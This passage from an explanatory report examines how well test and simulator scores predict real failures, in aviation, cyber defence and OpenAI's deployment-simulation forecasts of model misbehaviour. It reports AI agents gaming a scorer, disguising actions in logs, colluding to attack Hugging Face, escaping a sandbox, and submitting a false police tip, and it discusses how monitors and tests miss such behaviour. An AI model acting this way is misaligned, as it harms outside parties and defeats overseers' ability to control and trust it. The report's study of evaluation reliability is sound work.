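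The scores may also be a weak basis for predicting later performance. Tammsoo cites Mäses, who argues that many exercises reward scoring points and overlook the skills and teamwork behind a successful defence. Tammsoo also cites Maennel, who observes that evaluations after an exercise often depend on subjective interpretation and make little systematic use of digital records.

Studies of student competitions have a similar gap. In *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition*, Buchler, La Fleur and colleagues (2018) studied eight university teams that defended a fictional software company. The organisers scored each team on keeping services running, responding to incidents, completing business tasks and holding off attackers. Observers who sat with the teams rated their teamwork, and the students answered a survey about their skills and experience. Teams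 that collaborated well, had more experience and divided their roles clearly tended to score higher.

With eight teams, a simple correlation has to be strong, at about 0.71 or above, to be statistically significant, and even then its exact size is uncertain. The observers may also have rated teamwork more highly when they could see a team was winning. Experience could raise scores because experienced people defend networks better or because they know how competitions award points. An employer who used the score to choose staff would benefit only if the first explanation were true.

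Neither Tammsoo nor Buchler and colleagues tracked how the teams later performed in real incidents. Such a study would be hard to run because a serious intrusion may not come for years, by which time the students will have taken different jobs and the professional teams will have changed members. Organisations also face different attackers, and some never discover that an attacker got in. A high exercise score is therefore evidence that a team can do well in that exercise, but how well it predicts later performance is unknown.

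Simulated phishing gives researchers many more events to work with. In the university campaigns that Hydari and colleagues analysed, people who clicked on one fake email were about twice as likely as the others to click on the next. If the click rates in the two groups held steady from one email to the next, about 10% of staff would click each time, but only about a fifth of those people would have clicked on the previous email. An employer who gave extra protection only to previous clickers would miss about four fifths of the people who clicked next. These figures are also for predicting one simulation from another. Criminals choose different messages and targets, so the figures for real phishing could be better or worse.

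### When scores predict better

Simulator scores may predict poorly because the simulator leaves out something important or because the outcome is too noisy to predict. Koonce's results help separate these explanations. Five of the ten manoeuvres normally require the pilot to look outside, but the simulator had no outside view. For these five, simulator scores correlated with aircraft scores at only 0.32 to 0.50, compared with 0.51 to 0.81 for the five flown by instruments.

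The visual manoeuvres were harder to score, so the missing view may not be the only reason. Two observers on the same flight agreed at 0.49 to 0.67 on the visual manoeuvres and 0.89 to 0.95 on the instrument ones. Even a flight in the real aircraft predicted the visual score on the next flight at only 0.46, about as well as the simulator without a view did. Before paying for a more realistic suite, the makers of office gates would do well to check how consistently they can measure failures in offices.

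Consistent scoring probably also explains part of the difference between Koonce's results and those of Taylor and colleagues. Koonce's observers measured the size of each error, while the proficiency check recorded only a pass or fail. Reducing scores to pass or fail loses information, but with pass rates like those in the check, it would lower a correlation of 0.6 only to about 0.37, still far above 0.03. The instability of the check must account for much of the remaining difference.

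Researchers can also make simulator scores look more predictive by adjusting the scoring after they know the results. When Koonce weighted the ten manoeuvres equally, the correlations were 0.48, 0.72 and 0.49. Choosing the weights that best fitted the aircraft results raised them to 0.72, 0.87 and 0.65. Koonce then derived weights from half of the observers' records and applied them to the other half. The correlations fell from 0.73, 0.88 and 0.66 in the first half to 0.61, 0.62 and 0.51 in the second. Both halves covered the same pilots on the same flights, so the correlations might have fallen further with new pilots. A vendor that weights its scenarios to match last year's incidents should expect a similar fall in correlation with this year's incidents.

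A simulator can rank candidates accurately and still have a badly placed pass mark. Pilots in Koonce's motionless simulator made significantly more errors there than those whose simulator had fading motion, but the two groups flew the aircraft about equally well. A single pass mark for both simulators would have failed more of the first group, even though they flew about as well as the second. Passing an unsafe candidate is the more serious error for safety. If three gates miss 1, 2 and 3% of unsafe actions in a suite, and 4, 8 and 12% in offices, the correlation is a perfect 1. Yet an examiner who accepts any gate that misses no more than 1% in the suite will certify one that misses 4% in offices. To set the mark properly, the examiner needs the office failure rates themselves, from enough gates to show which rates have gone with each suite score.

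## Forecasts checked against deployed AI models

Flight schools and hospitals mostly lack data on real failure rates, but a chatbot's developer can collect it because software can grade hundreds of thousands of real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT, then checked those forecasts against the measured rates. Their method, deployment simulation, replays past conversations with a new model, so the researchers don't have to guess what users will ask.

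### How the forecast works

The procedure has five steps.

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. A grader (another language model with fixed instructions) labels each reply. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
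5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies.

If 20 of 200,000 regenerated replies contain harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. The researchers measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller, so an actual rate of 15 per 100,000 would give an error of 1.5. They add half an occurrence to each count to avoid dividing by zero.

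The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The same grader labels the replies from before and after release, so comparing them cannot reveal the grader's mistakes. If it missed half of all lies in both sets, the forecast could still look perfect.

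Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first reused each rate from the previous model. The second used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only nine of the behaviours. The researchers treat them as a strong example of traditional testing, but the study includes no forecast from a suite of invented scenarios like the vendor's.

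Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, since the researchers made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They registered the first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

### Whether misbehaviour rises or falls

A developer may first want to know whether a new model will be better or worse than the last one. The nine behaviours with challenging prompts, each compared across three changes of model, give 27 cases.

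| Actual change in rate | Cases | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

*How often each method predicted the direction of change*

The simulation was right 84% of the time for large changes across all 20 behaviours. For small changes, it was about as accurate as a coin toss.

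Much of the gap between the simulation's 92% and the challenging prompts' 54% comes from extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong in all three cases. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. Even so, the challenging prompts missed a real change in ChatGPT, where the extremism rate rose almost eighteenfold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, although only from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies.

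A developer also can't know before release which changes will be large. Sorting the 27 cases by the size of the predicted change avoids this problem. Based on the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases and got the direction right in ten. In one of the two misses, it predicted that the rate of help with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half with GPT-5.2, but the rate rose by about a quarter.

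### How often it happens

Williams and colleagues also compared the forecast rates with the actual ones for 60 pairs (20 behaviours in each of three models). The correlation was 0.91 on a log scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100.

Much of that correlation reflects lasting differences between behaviours. Every version conceals uncertainty far more often than it praises extremists, for example, so last year's rates would also correlate well with this year's. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the guess that nothing would change, with a median error of about 1.5 for both. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the same median for all the simulation's forecasts.

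| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Rates per 100,000 replies for five of the 20 behaviours*

The registered test scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the count that researchers later observed. The simulation did not beat the no-change guess on this score (p = 0.66). It did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. Common behaviours have the most influence on the average, and the simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools.

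Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than a guess of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the other nine. This split favours the simulation, because a guess of no change necessarily does badly where the rate changed a lot. Still, developers most need forecasts in those cases, and the simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly.

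The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast was about 21 times too low, and it predicted a large fall when the rate in fact more than tripled. A certifier with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have passed GPT-5.4 based on this forecast, but the model's actual rate was more than three times that limit.

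Based on the published rates, nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of 1.5. All nine were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error when certifying safety. One model is not enough to establish a lasting bias, but a certifier could not assume that such errors would cancel out.

The challenging prompts gave worse estimates than the simulation for six of the nine behaviours they covered. The researchers converted scores on those prompts into predicted real rates by fitting a line for each behaviour to the results of just three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 incidents per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

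The simulation's advantage over these estimates was statistically significant in the final analysis (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't consider this confirmatory because they corrected errors in the comparison figures after seeing the outcomes. The advantage was not significant with the forecasts they had registered before release (p = 0.13).

### Why the largest errors occurred

A replay's forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because users start having different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's real conversations using GPT-5.4 itself. Because these were the conversations the model really had, any gap between the simulated and actual rates, beyond chance, came from the environment. They measured the effect of the change in conversations by comparing this replay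 with the original one, which used conversations with GPT-5.2.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment's error and the remaining error multiply, so the environment must have contributed at least an eightfold error to the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. That is plausible because calculator hacking depends on how a model uses its browser.

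Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was running the models through different software from the live product. They have since fixed this, but report no forecast made with the corrected software and checked after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the next model in April, still describes the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased.

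The actual rates are also unstable. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions during the period may explain some of this. A single rate on a certificate therefore describes the weeks when it was measured and may not hold later, even if the same model is still in use.

### Whether replays look like tests

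Replaying real conversations should also make a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of its own conversations and test runs, and classify each as real use or a test. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations.

The researchers also searched the model's reasoning. In two groups of tests for scheming and cheating, 62 to 76% of runs included reasoning about how the model would be graded or monitored, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Explicit statements that the model was in such a test appeared in 1.2 to 26.8% of runs and 0.018% of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

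Some of the gap comes from the format of the traditional tests, which included mathematics exams and coding benchmarks. The detector often relied on obvious clues, such as a request for a file called "solution.py", so the comparison is weak evidence about carefully disguised synthetic tests. The researchers also didn't measure how much the lower awareness improved the forecasts. They showed that, in ordinary chat, replays avoid most signs of a test. But a replay can't contain a temptation that no user has yet put to a model, and testing such temptations is a common reason for inventing scenarios.

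### What the forecasts leave out

The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. Much of an office agent's work would fall into these groups. All the models and graders were OpenAI's own. Each replay covered a single reply, so the replays could not show how a user and a new model would influence each other over a long conversation.

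OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

The method depends on the automated audit to find unfamiliar misbehaviour. When the researchers applied the audit retrospectively to GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in this series of models. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, and the researchers conclude that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 examples. The conclusion assumes that the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times, and one past success is weak evidence for that assumption.

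Detecting deception is harder still, because graders often need to read the model's reasoning. If future models reason less openly, measured rates of deception could fall both before and after release even if behaviour doesn't improve.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

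In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. WildChat rates correlated with real rates at 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models separately on each behaviour, which is closer to a buyer's choice between products. The average rank correlation was 0.57.

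The forecasts were worst for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming unfinished work as complete. They say the errors were about 37 times larger for these six than for the other two kinds of misalignment. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight, because an error ratio can't be below 1, so the errors for the six would have to be at least about 37-fold. They may have measured the two figures differently. Worse forecasts for these behaviours would not be surprising, because two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

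Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long synthetic conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. They ranked 11 models from several companies by the problems found in WildChat replies, and the ranking matched Petri's almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

This agreement is encouraging for synthetic suites, but Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for it. Behaviour in ordinary conversations may reflect a general tendency that also governs behaviour in dangerous situations. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as poor judgement about what to refuse, in which case we can infer little about serious misconduct from the agreement. Newer models also tended to do better on both measures, so general progress alone would produce some agreement. Neither ranking comes from real use of the models.

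Other developers have begun to use WildChat as a stand-in for real traffic. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares WildChat prompts with the team's own safety suite by how often the output of Beam, a model that anyone can download, mentioned being tested. The rates were similar except on jailbreaks, where Beam's output sometimes noted the user's attempt. The comparison covers only remarks about testing, so it can't establish whether Beam's safety scores match its behaviour with real users.

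### Agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 past sessions in which OpenAI's staff worked with Codex.

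The imitating model could consult four sources: the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only connections to network services. If the new agent repeated an old command, the imitating model could return the old result. It could run other commands on the copied code. The original session also let it reproduce lost connections and other faults, which tend to increase misbehaviour.

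To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge the same opening with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of the four sources, and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the imitator, and the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for each role. A different judge might detect flaws that this one missed. A continuation can also look realistic and still lead an agent to a different decision, so the result does not establish that the simulation forecasts misbehaviour.

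Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself gave better evidence. According to OpenAI, the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour matched "just about, within error bars". This suggests the simulated environment was reasonably accurate for a model already in use. The replay doesn't test a forecast for a new model, which might take the work in directions the old sessions never covered.

OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-5.5 but has not published a comparison with the model's later behaviour. It predicted slightly more misbehaviour than with GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. The rate of misbehaviour at the second-highest severity level was 0.01% for both models, and none reached the highest level. At that rate, even 120,000 sessions would contain about 12 cases, too few to detect a modest difference between models.

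The monitor that counted these cases was also much better at detecting misbehaviour that its instructions described. With the relevant description removed, it rated fewer than half of the known serious cases as serious. OpenAI treats the forecast as an extra signal about use by its own staff, and cautions against reading it as a direct measure of safety for customers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another simulation, with more than 54,000 Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour it no longer detected. A comparison with Astra's real sessions would have the same weakness unless it used evidence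 from outside the model's reasoning, such as changed files or user complaints.

A live trial of Beam could eventually provide a more direct comparison. The model runs a vending business in its developer's New York office, where it sets prices, finds suppliers and deals with customers. Andon Labs, which tests autonomous agents, limits Beam's spending and requires a person to approve bank transfers. Because these controls could stop a harmful action before it took effect, the developers count attempts as well as completed actions. Andon Labs will turn selected moments into scenarios that it can replay many times with Beam and other models. The trial is still running, and a single business can't provide enough events to check a forecast of rare failures.

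So far, the nearest thing to a published check on agents is an internal trial of a model that works alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by staff exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company built new tests from those failures and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use. It gives no rates for the test results or the behaviour in use, and it added monitoring and other safeguards in the same period, so outsiders can't calculate how well the new tests predicted the improvement.

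## Case reports: tests passed and what followed

Accident investigators and AI developers have published detailed accounts of single failures that followed a reassuring test. Investigators can often trace the failure to the assumption that caused it, so a case report can show how a test misled people, but not how often tests do. If examiners certify 1,000 gates and ten later fail badly, investigators may write ten reports, but nobody will write up the other 990, so every certificate will look worthless to someone who reads only the reports.

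Anthropic has published a rare set of cases for which the total number of runs is known. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a July 2026 search of test logs for runs in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, according to Fortune (2026), or one for every 47,000 runs. One of those incidents covered four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, so at least six runs were involved, or one in 23,500. In August, Anthropic found logs that its first search had missed, and SecurityWeek reports that they contained a fourth incident. The same outside partner built all four tests, so the incidents are no more independent than the vendor's ten variants of one template, and nobody could use these figures to estimate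 the rate in tests that someone else built.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The closest parallel to certifying a safety control by scenario is Boeing's assessment of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. A high reading from one of the two angle sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

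Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't, and the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed that assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). In a flight simulator, Boeing's testers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and could feel the control column grow heavier. Boeing assumed that a trained crew would recognise these signs, correct the movement at once and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure to switch off the stabiliser's motor.

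Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the safety requirements for MCAS would be. After Boeing revised MCAS in 2016, pilots assessed the hazard in a simulator again, and the rating stayed the same.

The testers had reproduced the effect of a fault but not its cause. On three later flights, the cause was a false reading from an angle sensor, which also set off other alarms.

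| | Boeing's simulator test | The three flights |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Testers moved the stabiliser directly | One angle sensor read far too high |
| What the crew noticed | Trim wheel turning, heavier controls, nose dropping | The same signs, a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed |
| Crew's response | Boeing assumed immediate correction, then the memorised procedure | Different on each flight, and never as Boeing had assumed |

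*The MCAS hazard as tested and as crews met it*

On 29 October 2018, the crew of Lion Air flight 610 countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements of the stabiliser in six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few, and the crash killed all 189 people aboard. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault. After several movements they switched off the stabiliser's motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return, then switched it off for the rest of the flight and landed safely. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also appear to have used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling back. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again shortly before the crash, which killed 157 people.

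The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. The NTSB did not analyse the pilots' actions in its report, as its chairman stressed when the report came out, so the report can't be used to determine how much the alerts contributed to each accident.

More simulator sessions of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because they would also have left out the alarms. The vendor could make the same mistake when it tests the people who approve risky steps. Suppose managers reject 19 of 20 wrong payments when each appears alone on a screen. If a corrupted supplier list causes the wrong payments in a real office, managers will also face mismatched balances and angry suppliers, and may miss far more than one in 20. A more realistic test would corrupt the list and let the other problems follow.

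The NTSB cites earlier warnings of the danger, but none from a simulator test. In 2002 industry and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, called in a joint study for better ways to check assumptions about how people respond to failures. After an Air France crash in 2009, French investigators concluded that a succession of failure messages had kept the crew from diagnosing the fault quickly. Boeing's assumptions nevertheless matched the FAA's guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

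### American Airlines flight 587

An unrealistic simulator can also teach pilots a reaction that is dangerous in the air. On 12 November 2001, the tail fin of an Airbus A300-600 broke off over New York, and the crash killed all 260 people aboard and five on the ground. The first officer had overloaded the fin with unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal use, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004).

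In 1997 he had taken the airline's course on recovering from upsets, in which an aircraft rolls or pitches far outside its normal range. According to Plane & Pilot's *Pedal To The Metal*, instructors taught that the rudder could help control roll, and that even full rudder might be appropriate in extreme cases. In one simulator exercise, they told pilots their aircraft was taking off behind a heavy Boeing 747, whose wake can disturb a following aircraft.

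The NTSB found that this exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated view of wake turbulence and led him to associate it with aggressive recovery (reproduced in FAA, 2022). It also found that he could have developed control habits that would produce a very different response in flight.

The evidence shows only that the course could have influenced the first officer's actions. The NTSB also found that he tended to overreact to wake turbulence, and it named both the course and the design of the rudder system as contributing factors. Its members disagreed about which factor to list first. According to the NTSB's letter of recommendations, the staff draft listed the course first, and two members voted against moving the rudder system ahead of it.

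This case concerns training, so it does not show that a pilot passed a test and then failed. But an examiner using the same simulator might have approved of the reaction that was fatal. A developer who trains an office agent on exaggerated attacks runs a similar risk, because the agent may learn to delete any odd email, including customers' orders.

### A cyber defence team in practice and in earnest

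Mancuso, Amador and their colleagues at Regis University studied a 13-member cyber defence team from the Colorado National Guard during an exercise in May 2017. In February 2018 they watched the Guard's cyber defenders respond to a real attack on the state's transport department, which gave them an unusual chance to compare the two. No National Guard unit had previously helped a state agency in this way.

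During the exercise, software recorded whether each defended service was running, the mock attackers kept a journal, and a trainer playing the chief executive interrupted with demands. Team members also completed surveys about their personalities and teamwork. The results suggested that the team was good at pursuing goals but poor at questioning its own methods.

Mancuso and Amador do not report whether the same weakness appeared in the real incident, or how well the team performed in either event. A way of observing the work did visibly carry over. The responders again kept a log and reviewed their work afterwards, and the observers used both events to design a scheme for coaching team leaders. The conditions also differed, because in February the Guard had to work inside a large network that the attackers might still control, alongside government and company staff with different habits.

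Performance in the exercise and in the attack could in principle have been compared, because both the exercise software and an incident log can record when a service fails and when it returns. Even then, one team and one attack could not show how well exercise scores predict results in general.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well agents can break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

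OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox around the agents. ExploitGym itself tests hacking ability, so this was not a case of agents passing a safety suite and then misbehaving. OpenAI's summary doesn't describe the sandbox tests, but they missed previously unknown flaws that the agents found in a shared service for downloading software. A test with a single agent might also have been too weak. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

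OpenAI had also assumed it could safely run these evaluations without the safeguards and monitors it used elsewhere. Impossible tasks made that assumption riskier, because agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

The scoring was faulty too. Many agents had found a shortcut to the expected answers early on, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have received full marks without the attack.

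This fault may have inflated earlier scores. METR estimates that 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible to solve in the intended way. Yet only 198 tasks had never yielded a correct answer. If both figures are right, OpenAI's models had already answered at least 70 of the flawed tasks correctly, presumably by some unintended route.

METR also found actions that agents had disguised in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 logs it examined. These trials were all small, but they matter to any auditor who scores an agent by reading its logs.

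There had been warnings, but not from a scenario suite. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the download service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the evaluations.

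URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of an earlier METR report, reports that agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks that need at least eight hours. Cheating on ExploitGym was therefore predictable from formal tests, but an attack on another company was not.

OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure only after the break-in. In that evaluation, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A good result for ChatGPT would therefore have been little evidence of how the same model would behave in an internal test, which falls outside those conditions.

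OpenAI adds that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. During the investigation, the company used hindsight to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour. If the current monitor includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same incident it had used to improve it, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a new one.

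Isolation failed for a simpler reason in the four Anthropic incidents. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of what Claude does when it knows a target is real. The mistake may not fully explain what happened, since SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic was most concerned about reckless behaviour by one model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the same model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online.

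### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which Anthropic had asked a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. On 18 July the model submitted a message claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

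Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A scorer that defined unsafe behaviour by the same list might well have passed the run. The vendor's six templates have this weakness too, because none covers an agent that lies to an outsider.

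The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. There seems to be no public record of an earlier suite that tested whether the model would make false statements on web forms.

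### An exercise that foresaw a failure

Before the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic had put an early version of its Claude Mythos model in a sandbox and told it to try to get out. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* reports that the model succeeded and emailed the researcher in charge. It then posted details of its escape on several public websites without being asked.

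The exercise showed that a capable model could escape its containment and then go beyond its instructions, and both things happened again in July. It did not show that OpenAI's agents would leave a sandbox without being told to, or that hundreds of them would cooperate. Still, Anthropic described the result in the model's system card, so other developers had reason to doubt that a sandbox would hold. Hindsight makes this exercise look better, just as it makes failed tests look worse. Developers run many exercises whose alarming results never recur in real use, and few people write about those.

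### Which links broke

Sorted by the chain from score to certificate, the cases look like this.

| Case | Link that broke | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Resemblance to real use | The simulator test left out the alarms that a faulty sensor sets off |
| Flight 587 | Resemblance to real use | The exercise may have exaggerated wake turbulence and rewarded the wrong reaction |
| Colorado National Guard | Unknown | Nobody compared performance in the exercise and the incident |
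| Hugging Face, the sandbox | Resemblance to real use | Its tests missed the flaws that a large group of agents found |
| Hugging Face, the benchmark | Scoring and sample | The scorer accepted answers obtained by cheating, and agents shared their discoveries |
| False police tip | Meaning of the label | The list of forbidden actions did not cover a harmful one |

*Where each case broke the chain*

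The four Anthropic incidents don't fit the table, because the chain concerns what can be concluded from a score and their main fault was that the test itself could do harm. At Hugging Face, poor isolation caused harm and also made the score less reliable, since runs in which agents exchange answers are no longer independent trials.

None of these cases clearly involves a system that behaved well because it recognised a test. Thinking about the scorer led the agents at OpenAI into some of their worst behaviour. A model that behaved well only under observation would be harder to catch, so the absence of such a model from the case reports is weak evidence that none exists.

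None of the failures came simply from running too few scenarios, probably because of how people choose cases to investigate. Suppose a gate passes 60 sound scenarios and then makes an error that occurs once in a hundred cases. Sixty scenarios could easily miss that error, so investigators have no mistaken assumption to uncover, and the failure is unlikely to become a case report.

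## What a better suite would need

The gate vendor needs to decide what a pass should show before it writes another scenario. "The gate stops unsafe actions" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which offices to imitate, what counts as unsafe, or how many failures are too many.

### A claim that can fail

Suppose the vendor's customers are small offices, each with an agent that handles about 100 tasks a day. The vendor names the agent, its version and its tools, and limits the claim to ordinary work with mail, calendars, internal messages and shared files. A person must approve every payment, deletion and file sent outside the company, so the claim excludes those actions and three of the six original templates. Colleagues can correct most of the remaining mistakes. The customers agree to tolerate an unsafe action in one task in 200 (0.5%), which is about one every two days in a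 typical office.

These exclusions reduce the vendor's sales and take up its customers' time. Payments may be a buyer's main reason for wanting a gate, but showing that the gate fails rarely enough for payments would take tens of thousands of trials. An auditor can check a fixed limit and a human approval step far more easily.

The claim should also specify the agent's standing instructions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* ran 12 agents through every scenario under two sets of instructions. One told the agent it was trusted to work independently within its normal duties, and the other stressed that actions outside those duties were prohibited. For most kinds of risk, the agents acted unsafely less often under the stricter wording. A customer who softens the instructions is therefore using a system the vendor has not tested.

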